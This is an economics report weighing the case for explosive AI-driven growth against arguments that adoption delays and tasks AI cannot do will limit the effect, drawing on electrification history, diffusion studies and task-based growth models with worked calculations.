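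Potlogea and Ho do not take the model's dates seriously. At its default settings it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They are also unsure why real investors spend so much less than would be optimal in the model. Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or they may know about obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho conclude that anyone who is nearly certain that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't, is overconfident.

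GATE is good evidence that growth can be very fast even if a few tasks remain hard to automate. Potlogea and Ho count a task as automated when AI is able to do it, so "30 percent automated" does not mean that AI already does 30 percent of the world's work. GATE is therefore not evidence about adoption.

### Whether capable AI removes its own barriers

The translation agency from the start of this report shows how the argument about adoption is supposed to work. To use AI today, the agency has to choose a system, connect it to its files, find out what its clients will accept and retrain its staff. An AI that could do a manager's job would do most of this itself. It would learn the house style from corrections, as a new employee does, and rearrange the work around its own strengths. If the agency still refused to use it, somebody could set up a rival run almost entirely by AI, with lower prices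 and nobody to retrain, and the old agency would have to adopt AI too or close.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that firms already know how to take on a new colleague, so they would need to reorganise far less than they do for new software. Besiroglu similarly argues that earlier technologies needed many expensive changes at once across the economy, while AI that can do everything a person can would fit into existing processes with fewer of them.

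Proponents argue that the rewards would be large enough to overcome the remaining resistance. Besiroglu expects AI to be able to raise output many times over, which would give people strong reasons to abolish or evade any rule in the way. He also estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given system fell by about 60 percent a year, so that within ten years hobbyists could afford to train systems that only the largest companies could afford at the time. Enforcing a ban would soon require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Davidson adds that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough.

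One country might eventually be enough to raise world growth to 30 percent a year, but it would take time. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output grows by 50 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. World growth would reach 30 percent only after about 13 years, when that country produced more than half of world output. Its rivals would probably copy it well before then. That is the strongest part of Davidson's point, but it is a claim about how governments behave.

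Clancy doubts that any single obstacle would stop AI but expects many small ones to slow it down. New drugs need clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Voters may want people to make the final decisions in politics and the courts. Even learning on the job, which is supposed to remove obstacles, could be slow. Much of what workers know isn't in any dataset, so an AI might have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work produces examples no faster than that. A company could then copy the trained system thousands of times, but training the first one would still take years.

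Clancy also argues that Besiroglu's reasoning is circular. Besiroglu suggests that AI could reduce workers' political power and so weaken their ability to demand regulation, but this assumes that AI is already very powerful and widely used. If small obstacles keep it from getting that far, it never has the political effect that was supposed to remove them. The same problem applies to the AI-run rival agency, which needs a bank account, insurance and clients who will trust it with their contracts. Being better at translation does not automatically provide any of these.

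Advocates usually assume this step and rarely offer evidence for it. GATE has no adoption stage. Davidson lists regulation and the time people need to adjust among the factors that might keep growth below 30 percent. He puts the chance that some such bottleneck would do so at less than half, but says he has spent very little time on the question. Sarma and colleagues, who set out the reasoning about self-deploying AI, treat the speed of adoption as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree.

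If rapid capability gain is enough to disrupt society, each new generation of AI should take less time and human effort to put to work than the last, and firms built around AI should take customers from older firms that adopt it slowly. Both effects should be observable before AI can do everything. If better models kept arriving and neither effect appeared, the claim would look much weaker. Today's adoption figures cannot settle the matter, and the evidence so far is mixed enough to support an opposing position.

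### AI that speeds up AI research

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. This matters to the argument mainly because it shortens the timetable. If AI improves fast enough, the tasks it cannot yet do may not hold it back for long.

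A loop of this kind produces explosive progress only if each round of improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Engineers have long used better computer chips to design the next ones, for example, without this happening.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, which raises the score by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those points must then double research productivity again,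 which takes a gain of about 15 percent per point.

The actual gain per point is probably below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still in doubt. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was probably too high. But the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future even though it was not when they did the calculation.

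In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, shows why better AI might not be enough even inside an AI company. He separates two kinds of progress. *Capability*, in his narrow sense, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

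Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. At first the AI can do only half of the tasks, but a more capable model learns to do nearly all of them. This helps a lot, because the other half no longer has to wait for people. But the laboratory still has the equivalent of only 1,100 researchers, and its AI researchers now have to cover more tasks. Once the work is evenly spread, learning further tasks adds nothing, and progress slows because new ideas keep getting harder to find. To get more out of the same computers, the laboratory has to make each AI researcher use less computing power or do its tasks better. Tadepalli counts both as efficiency.

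If efficiency alone improves, the laboratory may have the equivalent of a million AI researchers, but its progress is limited by how fast 100 people can finish the tasks that AI cannot do.

Tadepalli then compares each kind of progress with the growth in research effort. The efficiency of AI has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and an explosion needs more than one. For capability he uses *time horizons*, which the research organisation METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After adjusting for the contribution of bigger computers, he gets a ratio of 3.45, far above the threshold, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

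Neither figure is precise. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49 percent led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of it would settle more than any further argument about how capable the models are.

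Tadepalli's model omits some important factors. AI companies need computing power for experiments in addition to AI researchers, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion that the model allows. The model also holds the number of chips fixed. A company whose AI earns more money can buy more chips, which would relieve the shortage, but building chip factories and data centres takes longer than improving software. Other omissions may lead the model to understate progress. It doesn't include the complete automation of research, or account separately for AI with much better judgement than the best human researchers. The AI Futures Project expects both to matter.

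Even if the acceleration happens, it might have little effect on the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* abilities that improve AI algorithms from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. Progress could be fast in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and remain slow in work where success is hard to judge. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on FrontierMath and on freelance projects fits this pattern. Narrow progress could lead to broader gains, for instance if it produced AI that learned new jobs from very few examples. Such AI would also support the argument about adoption, which requires systems that learn quickly on the job.

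Local opposition can also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Who holds the view and what they forecast

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the whole argument. In 2024 he considered it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that automated research might then produce a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that economic growth might reach 30 percent a year or more.

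The AI Futures Project forecasts similar dates. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow it down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cunningham and colleagues quote a slightly more cautious forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

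These last two forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and they could come true without any effect on output by those dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the economy itself could grow 10 to 15 percent a year. That is below the threshold for explosive growth but faster than any large economy at the technological frontier has ever sustained. Davidson is less confident than any of them. He puts the chance that AI able to do every job more cheaply than people would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three, and in 2021 he read the economic data as a sign that explosive growth would not come within 20 years.

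Aschenbrenner himself allowed for delays. He thought the law might keep requiring human doctors and lawyers even when AI was much better at their jobs, and that people would resist the pace of change, so GDP growth would lag behind what AI could do.

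## The case that adoption sets the pace

Aschenbrenner treated licensing laws and public resistance as delays to a change that would come anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think such delays determine how fast the change comes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI's large economic effects will take decades, however fast the technology improves.

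The prediction depends on what people and organisations do with AI models, not on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they might have missed the point, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about the argument. The rise in test scores since then therefore doesn't refute it.

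### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the essay, divides the path from a new technique to its effects on society into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliability, and the last stretch from demonstration to product |
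| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limit on methods. They suspect AI research advances more slowly than the large number of papers suggests, but they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

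At the product stage, a system has to work reliably for customers, which takes practice in the real world. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely make each round of driving much bigger than the last. Most products are less dangerous than cars, but they often need knowledge that organisations never write down, so a system may have to learn the work separately in each industry or even each firm.

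Early adopters then have to find out what the product is good for, learn which mistakes to watch for and change their habits. Adaptation is harder to predict, because many parties often have to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. The stages also affect one another. Developers learn what to fix from how people use their products, so slow adoption also slows product development.

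Adoption was fast in translation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that language models made a translation app fairly trivial to build, and they name translators and copywriters among the few occupations that had already lost a substantial number of jobs. New AI capabilities can evidently affect jobs quickly when a product needs little development and clients tolerate its mistakes. Much of the dispute is about how many occupations resemble translation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few do.

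### Why benchmark scores say little about usefulness

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam emphasises knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and hardly tests the skills that lawyers use with clients. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because it has right answers. Automating the drafting of court filings would change the profession far more, but drafting is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no single right answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes from such cases that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

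Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials in which professionals use AI for realistic work. In 2025 they interpreted the existing trials as showing modest benefits, mostly from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

Newer tests such as the Remote Labor Index are more realistic, and scores on that index have risen quickly too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that agents can now work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. They think ordinary benchmarks cannot cover such work, partly because of cost, and recommend *open-world evaluations*, in which researchers give an agent a long real-world task and study closely what it does.

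Such evaluations can also mislead. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not tell how much the agents had copied from the many student-built operating systems online. The result is still evidence of capability, but it doesn't show that a software company could rely on agents to build its next product.

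### Why safety-critical fields move slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. Newer methods are harder to understand, so it is harder to foresee how they will fail.

Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One variable it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting the illness from its treatment.

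Some hospitals were careful. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Beyond the Buzz* reports that the US health system MetroHealth ran the tool silently for a year to see whether it helped, then switched it on only in the emergency department. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced it since 2017, and it never had to pass a review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator. The case therefore also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, because an unreliable system spread widely in a field where they expect safety to slow adoption, and whether anyone tested it first depended on the hospital.

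Doctors have adopted AI more readily for paperwork than for diagnosis. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, has introduced AI note-taking across 40 hospitals, according to the 2026 newsletter article *The Deployment Has Already Happened*. The *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

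A profession may survive even if AI becomes very good at its central task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that projections now show radiology growing for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are still better than AI at any particular skill. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Licensing, liability and rising demand for scans are other possible explanations, and this example doesn't show which are correct.

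### What factories had to rebuild for electricity

The main historical evidence for slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to the History News Network's retelling, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

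*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room or factory.

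Factories moved to electricity in three steps:

1. **A motor replaced the steam engine.** The shafts and belts stayed, and in some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. This was common in the early 1890s.
2. **Each group of machines got its own motor and a short shaft.** Owners could put related machines together and switch off a department that had no work. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way.
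3. **Each machine got its own motor.** The overhead shafts disappeared. Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, and cranes could travel overhead.

The energy savings from electric drive were too small to justify the trouble of switching. Group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at most about 0.75 percent of those costs. The larger gains came from the new layout. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

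Factories first drove machines with electric motors in about 1883, but electricity still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for driving machinery in 1899. Its share reached 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the 1920s. Productivity therefore didn't clearly improve until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened.

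Factory owners spent only part of that time reorganising. They were also waiting for better motors and cheaper electricity. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for any factory that needed a lot of power. Rapid improvement in AI would shorten this kind of wait. Owners also had to learn how best to use electricity. Engineers were still defending group motors in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

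Historians also disagree about how much of the boom electricity caused. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economic historian Richard Langlois notes that productivity growth in the 1920s was spread broadly across industries. He prefers to credit America's willingness to let new firms destroy old ones. But electricity could also explain the broad growth, since nearly every industry used it. The two explanations may overlap, since letting old firms fail would have helped factories built around electricity replace the rest.

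### How long other technologies took

Economists have measured the spread of new technologies since at least 1957, when Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest. He found that the share of corn land planted with it followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling:

share using it = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × years))

Here *b* sets the speed and *a* fixes the curve's position in time. A technology that will eventually reach a tenth of its possible users can at first grow just as fast as one that will reach all of them, so rapid early growth is weak evidence of how widely a technology will be adopted.

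Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag has fallen from 65 years for tractors and 49 for electricity to 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But solar power, which Fink et al. date to the first silicon cell in 1954, took 56 years.

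These figures measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, which is a much smaller change than reorganising work around it. For 4G, Fink and colleagues count everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The two-year lag is strong evidence that access to digital technology can spread very quickly, but it does not measure how long a factory or law firm takes to change.

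The estimated time for a new technology to spread within an economy is longer. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, quotes him as saying that a lag of only three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2023), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, used job postings to track hiring for work related to new technologies, and found that this hiring takes around 50 years to spread geographically.

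### How widely people use AI

AI adoption so far looks fast or slow depending on whether one counts the people who can use AI, the people who sometimes use it, or the work that organisations have rebuilt around it.

Access has spread extremely fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor object to how people use such numbers, particularly in a popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users. The chart compares a free chatbot with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million, which they took as a sign that ChatGPT had run out of curious early users. If growth did slow, it recovered, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

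Daily use of AI at work is much less common than occasional use. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A business counts as a user whether it uses AI to draft an occasional email or to run its customer service.

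Hours of use are a better guide to economic effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that each hour with AI produced about a quarter more. AI agents have become common since then, so the share of hours is almost certainly higher now. Gallup's figures don't measure how much higher, because someone who uses AI every day may use it for five minutes or eight hours.

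The same study reported that the personal computer had reached 20 percent of adults three years after its mass-market release, while generative AI reached 40 percent in two. But a computer was a large purchase, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours than people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

People also leave much of the capability available to them unused. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply after GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that products matter more than raw capability. It is also evidence for their opponents, because one software release removed a barrier that users had not overcome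 in almost a year.

Reorganised work is the hardest to count, and the history of electricity shows that people can use a technology without reorganising work around it. By 1909, electric motors supplied a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery, but many factories had not yet changed their layout, and productivity growth had not picked up. Similarly, a translator may run every page through AI while the agency keeps its old prices, deadlines and checks. Anthropic has reorganised its work much more, but it is an exception.

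People who think AI is spreading at record speed usually cite access, while sceptics cite hours or depth of use. Both sets of figures can be right, but only evidence that work has been reorganised would show that AI is past the stage that held electricity back.

### Objections

Software reaches people faster than motors did. A factory owner had to buy motors, wire the building and perhaps move the machines, whereas a new model appears overnight in an app that people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they think immediate access has made AI spread only slightly faster, since people still have to learn and organisations still have to change. In the 1990s, people waited years to be able to afford computers and internet connections, but many learned to use them at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI's spread feels much faster because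 everyone now has to keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

A reader replying to the guide on AI as Normal Technology accepted its criticism of the ChatGPT chart but thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably underestimating how fast and how far AI was spreading. The reader pointed to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than that of almost any other companies in history. Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups, because customers who get nothing from a product tend to stop paying. But it could come from a small group of heavy users, so it doesn't show that adoption is broad.

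A more serious possibility is that capable AI could do the adapting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology, in laws, institutions and other people's decisions, so a better-designed system cannot remove them. Their argument is stronger for medical licensing than for a badly organised office, which a capable system might well help to fix. They also write in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

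The history of electrification partly supports their caution. By 1897, some firms were already building factories around electric power. One of them, the Keating Wheel Company, spread the workshops of its new Connecticut plant across six wings that would have been hard to reach with line shafts. Yet national productivity growth did not speed up for another two decades. A firm built around AI needs no new factory, however, so such firms might replace older ones sooner.

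Competition could also weaken some of the speed limits. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But they also say that if a person has to approve every decision AI makes, the approval usually becomes a formality or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They expect firms to settle on audits and monitoring instead, which are cheaper and would slow AI down less.

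People who accept the economic argument may still reject the rest. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will affect the labour market slowly, but he considers its dangers abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

### What would count against the thesis

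A commenter writing in German on AI as Normal Technology asks what could refute the idea if slow and fast adoption, and small and large harms, can all count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor invite this question in their guide when they call their core claim almost tautological, because the claim is only that a long chain of causes lies between capability and social effects. Even if AI transformed most workplaces by 2030, someone could still say that the chain existed and that its steps had been unusually quick.

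The prediction about timing is much easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so even the five-year lag that Kalyani would find remarkable ends in late 2027.

Griliches's curve gives a rough idea of how soon the evidence could tell a fast path from a slow one. Suppose people used AI for 3.5 percent of working hours in 2024, the top of the range in the study, and that it could eventually reach all of them. The table compares a path on which it reaches half of all hours by 2030 with one on which that takes until 2044:

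| Year | Half of hours by 2030 | Half of hours by 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 2026 | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 2028 | 25 percent | 7 percent |
| 2030 | 50 percent | 9 percent |

In 2026, the two paths are close enough that differences between surveys could hide the gap, but by 2028 they are far apart. The curve is only an approximation. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-shape stops fitting once one counts how intensively people use a technology.

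If AI use reached a quarter of all working hours by 2028, that would be a serious problem for the thesis, but given electricity's long delay, it would not be enough to refute it. Firms across many industries, not only software, would also have to be changing how they divide up work, whom they hire and who checks the results. The strongest counterevidence would come from medicine, law and public administration, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change. If hospitals and courts routinely let AI make consequential decisions within a few years of its becoming able to, adoption would have failed to set the pace in the fields where it should matter most.

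## The case that tasks AI cannot do hold back the effect

Even if hospitals, courts and factories used AI wherever it worked, total output might rise only a little, or rise late, because AI would make some work nearly free and leave the rest as slow and expensive as before. Economists have made this case by adding up the savings on each kind of task, and by calculating how far output can grow while people still have to do some of the work.

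### Adding up the savings

If AI cuts the cost of an activity by a fifth, and the activity makes up a tenth of the economy, the economy saves about 2 percent of its resources. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this rule to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in TFP = share of work affected × average cost saving on it

| Input | Acemoglu's figure | Basis | Effect of AI progress since |
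|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect | 19.9 percent | Ratings of tasks from the time of GPT-4 | Higher |
| Part of that worth automating within ten years | 23 percent | A study of computer vision | Probably higher |
| Saving on labour costs | 27 percent | Experiments with writing and customer-service assistants | Higher where AI finishes the whole job |
| Saving on all costs | 14.4 percent | Labour is just over half the cost | Rises with the saving on labour |

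Taking 23 percent of 19.9 percent leaves 4.6 percent of all work. Saving 14.4 percent on that work comes to 0.66 percent, the most Acemoglu expected AI to add to TFP in total over ten years. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, the figure fell to 0.53 percent.

His result depends heavily on the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares it with an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect AI to raise annual TFP growth by 0.7 percentage points, about ten times as much. The asset manager AllianceBernstein notes that Aghion and Bunel used the same method and changed only the assumptions.

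AI progress since 2024 favours the higher estimate. The task ratings were for models that answered questions, but agents now complete many whole freelance projects. The estimate of how much is worth automating came from computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. A general model spreads that cost over millions of users. The estimate of labour savings came from tools that helped workers go faster. An agent that does the whole job saves more labour, though the time someone spends checking its work reduces the saving.

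Suppose AI could affect half of all work, half of that were worth automating, and doing so cut labour costs by 50 percent. The total gain would be 6.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.65 percent a year. Even with these very generous inputs, the formula gives a gain that is valuable but far from explosive growth. However, it counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, where many people expect AI to matter most.

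It is also reliable only for fairly small savings. If a large part of work became almost free, workers would move and prices would change throughout the economy. The size of the gain would then depend on how well abundant things could substitute for scarce ones.

### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and better engines would not have prevented the accident. It partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In such models, the worst or scarcest part of a process, which economists call a *weak link*, limits the whole.

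The economist Charles Jones applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones went on leave from Stanford in mid-2026 to join the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm. He also co-leads the task force, which advises the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. His March paper with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, came out before the move, and its main result is much less favourable to AI companies' growth forecasts than one might expect from a future employee.

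The argument is older than the current AI boom. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate, with workers keeping a large share of income. They drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, people spend a growing share of their money on the slow ones.

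### The elasticity of substitution

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how readily users replace one task with another when prices change. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, users buy about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

Suppose the translation agency's clients spend as much on translating contracts as on having lawyers review them, and AI then halves the price of translation. If σ is 1, clients buy twice as much translation relative to legal review, and their spending on the two stays equal. If σ is 2, they buy four times as much, so translation takes most of their budget. But if σ is 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much, and spend about 71 cents on translation for every dollar they spend on review. When σ is below 1, a task's share of total spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper.

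Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income that went to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent, while computing power kept growing enormously. That fits a σ below 1, although computers of that period could rarely do a whole job.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3. They cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for how easily firms replace labour with capital, and argue that σ must be lower because those estimates also include the effect of firms handing a task from a person to a machine.

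### How far output can rise

The value of σ determines how much an economy can gain if AI does part of the work for nothing. The calculation is simplest at σ = 0.5, where total output is

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ amount of each task)

An example economy has ten tasks of equal cost, with ten workers on each. The workers on each task produce 1 unit of it, and the economy's output is also set at 1. AI then starts doing three of the tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost.

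1. For the three free tasks, 1 ÷ amount falls to zero, because the amount is unlimited.
2. The 30 workers who used to do them join the other 70, so each remaining task has 14.3 workers instead of 10. Its amount rises to 1.43, and 1 ÷ 1.43 is 0.7.
3. The average over all ten tasks is (3 × 0 + 7 × 0.7) ÷ 10 = 0.49.
4. Output is 1 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.04.

Output has doubled, and it cannot rise further until AI can do another task. Better AI for the three free tasks would add nothing, since the economy already has as much of each as it can use.

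The same steps work for any σ below 1 and any share of the work. If α (alpha) is the share that becomes free, by initial spending, the remaining tasks each get 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as many workers as before. Putting that into the general formula,

output = (average of amount^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

gives the ceiling:

highest possible output ÷ starting output = (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
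|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.7 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 50 percent | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 90 percent | 27 times | 100 times | about 2,150 times |

Partial automation can therefore raise output only up to a ceiling, however good the AI is. With σ at 0.5 and 30 percent of the work free, the extra growth would be 7.4 percent a year if the economy took ten years to reach the ceiling and 2.4 percent a year if it took 30, and it would stop once the economy got there.

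The last tasks to be automated raise output the most. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of all work multiplies output by 4, automating the next 40 percent multiplies it by another 25, and going from 90 to 95 percent quadruples it again. An economist who thinks AI will stall at half of all work and an engineer who thinks it will reach 95 percent can therefore predict output levels that differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree on every other number.

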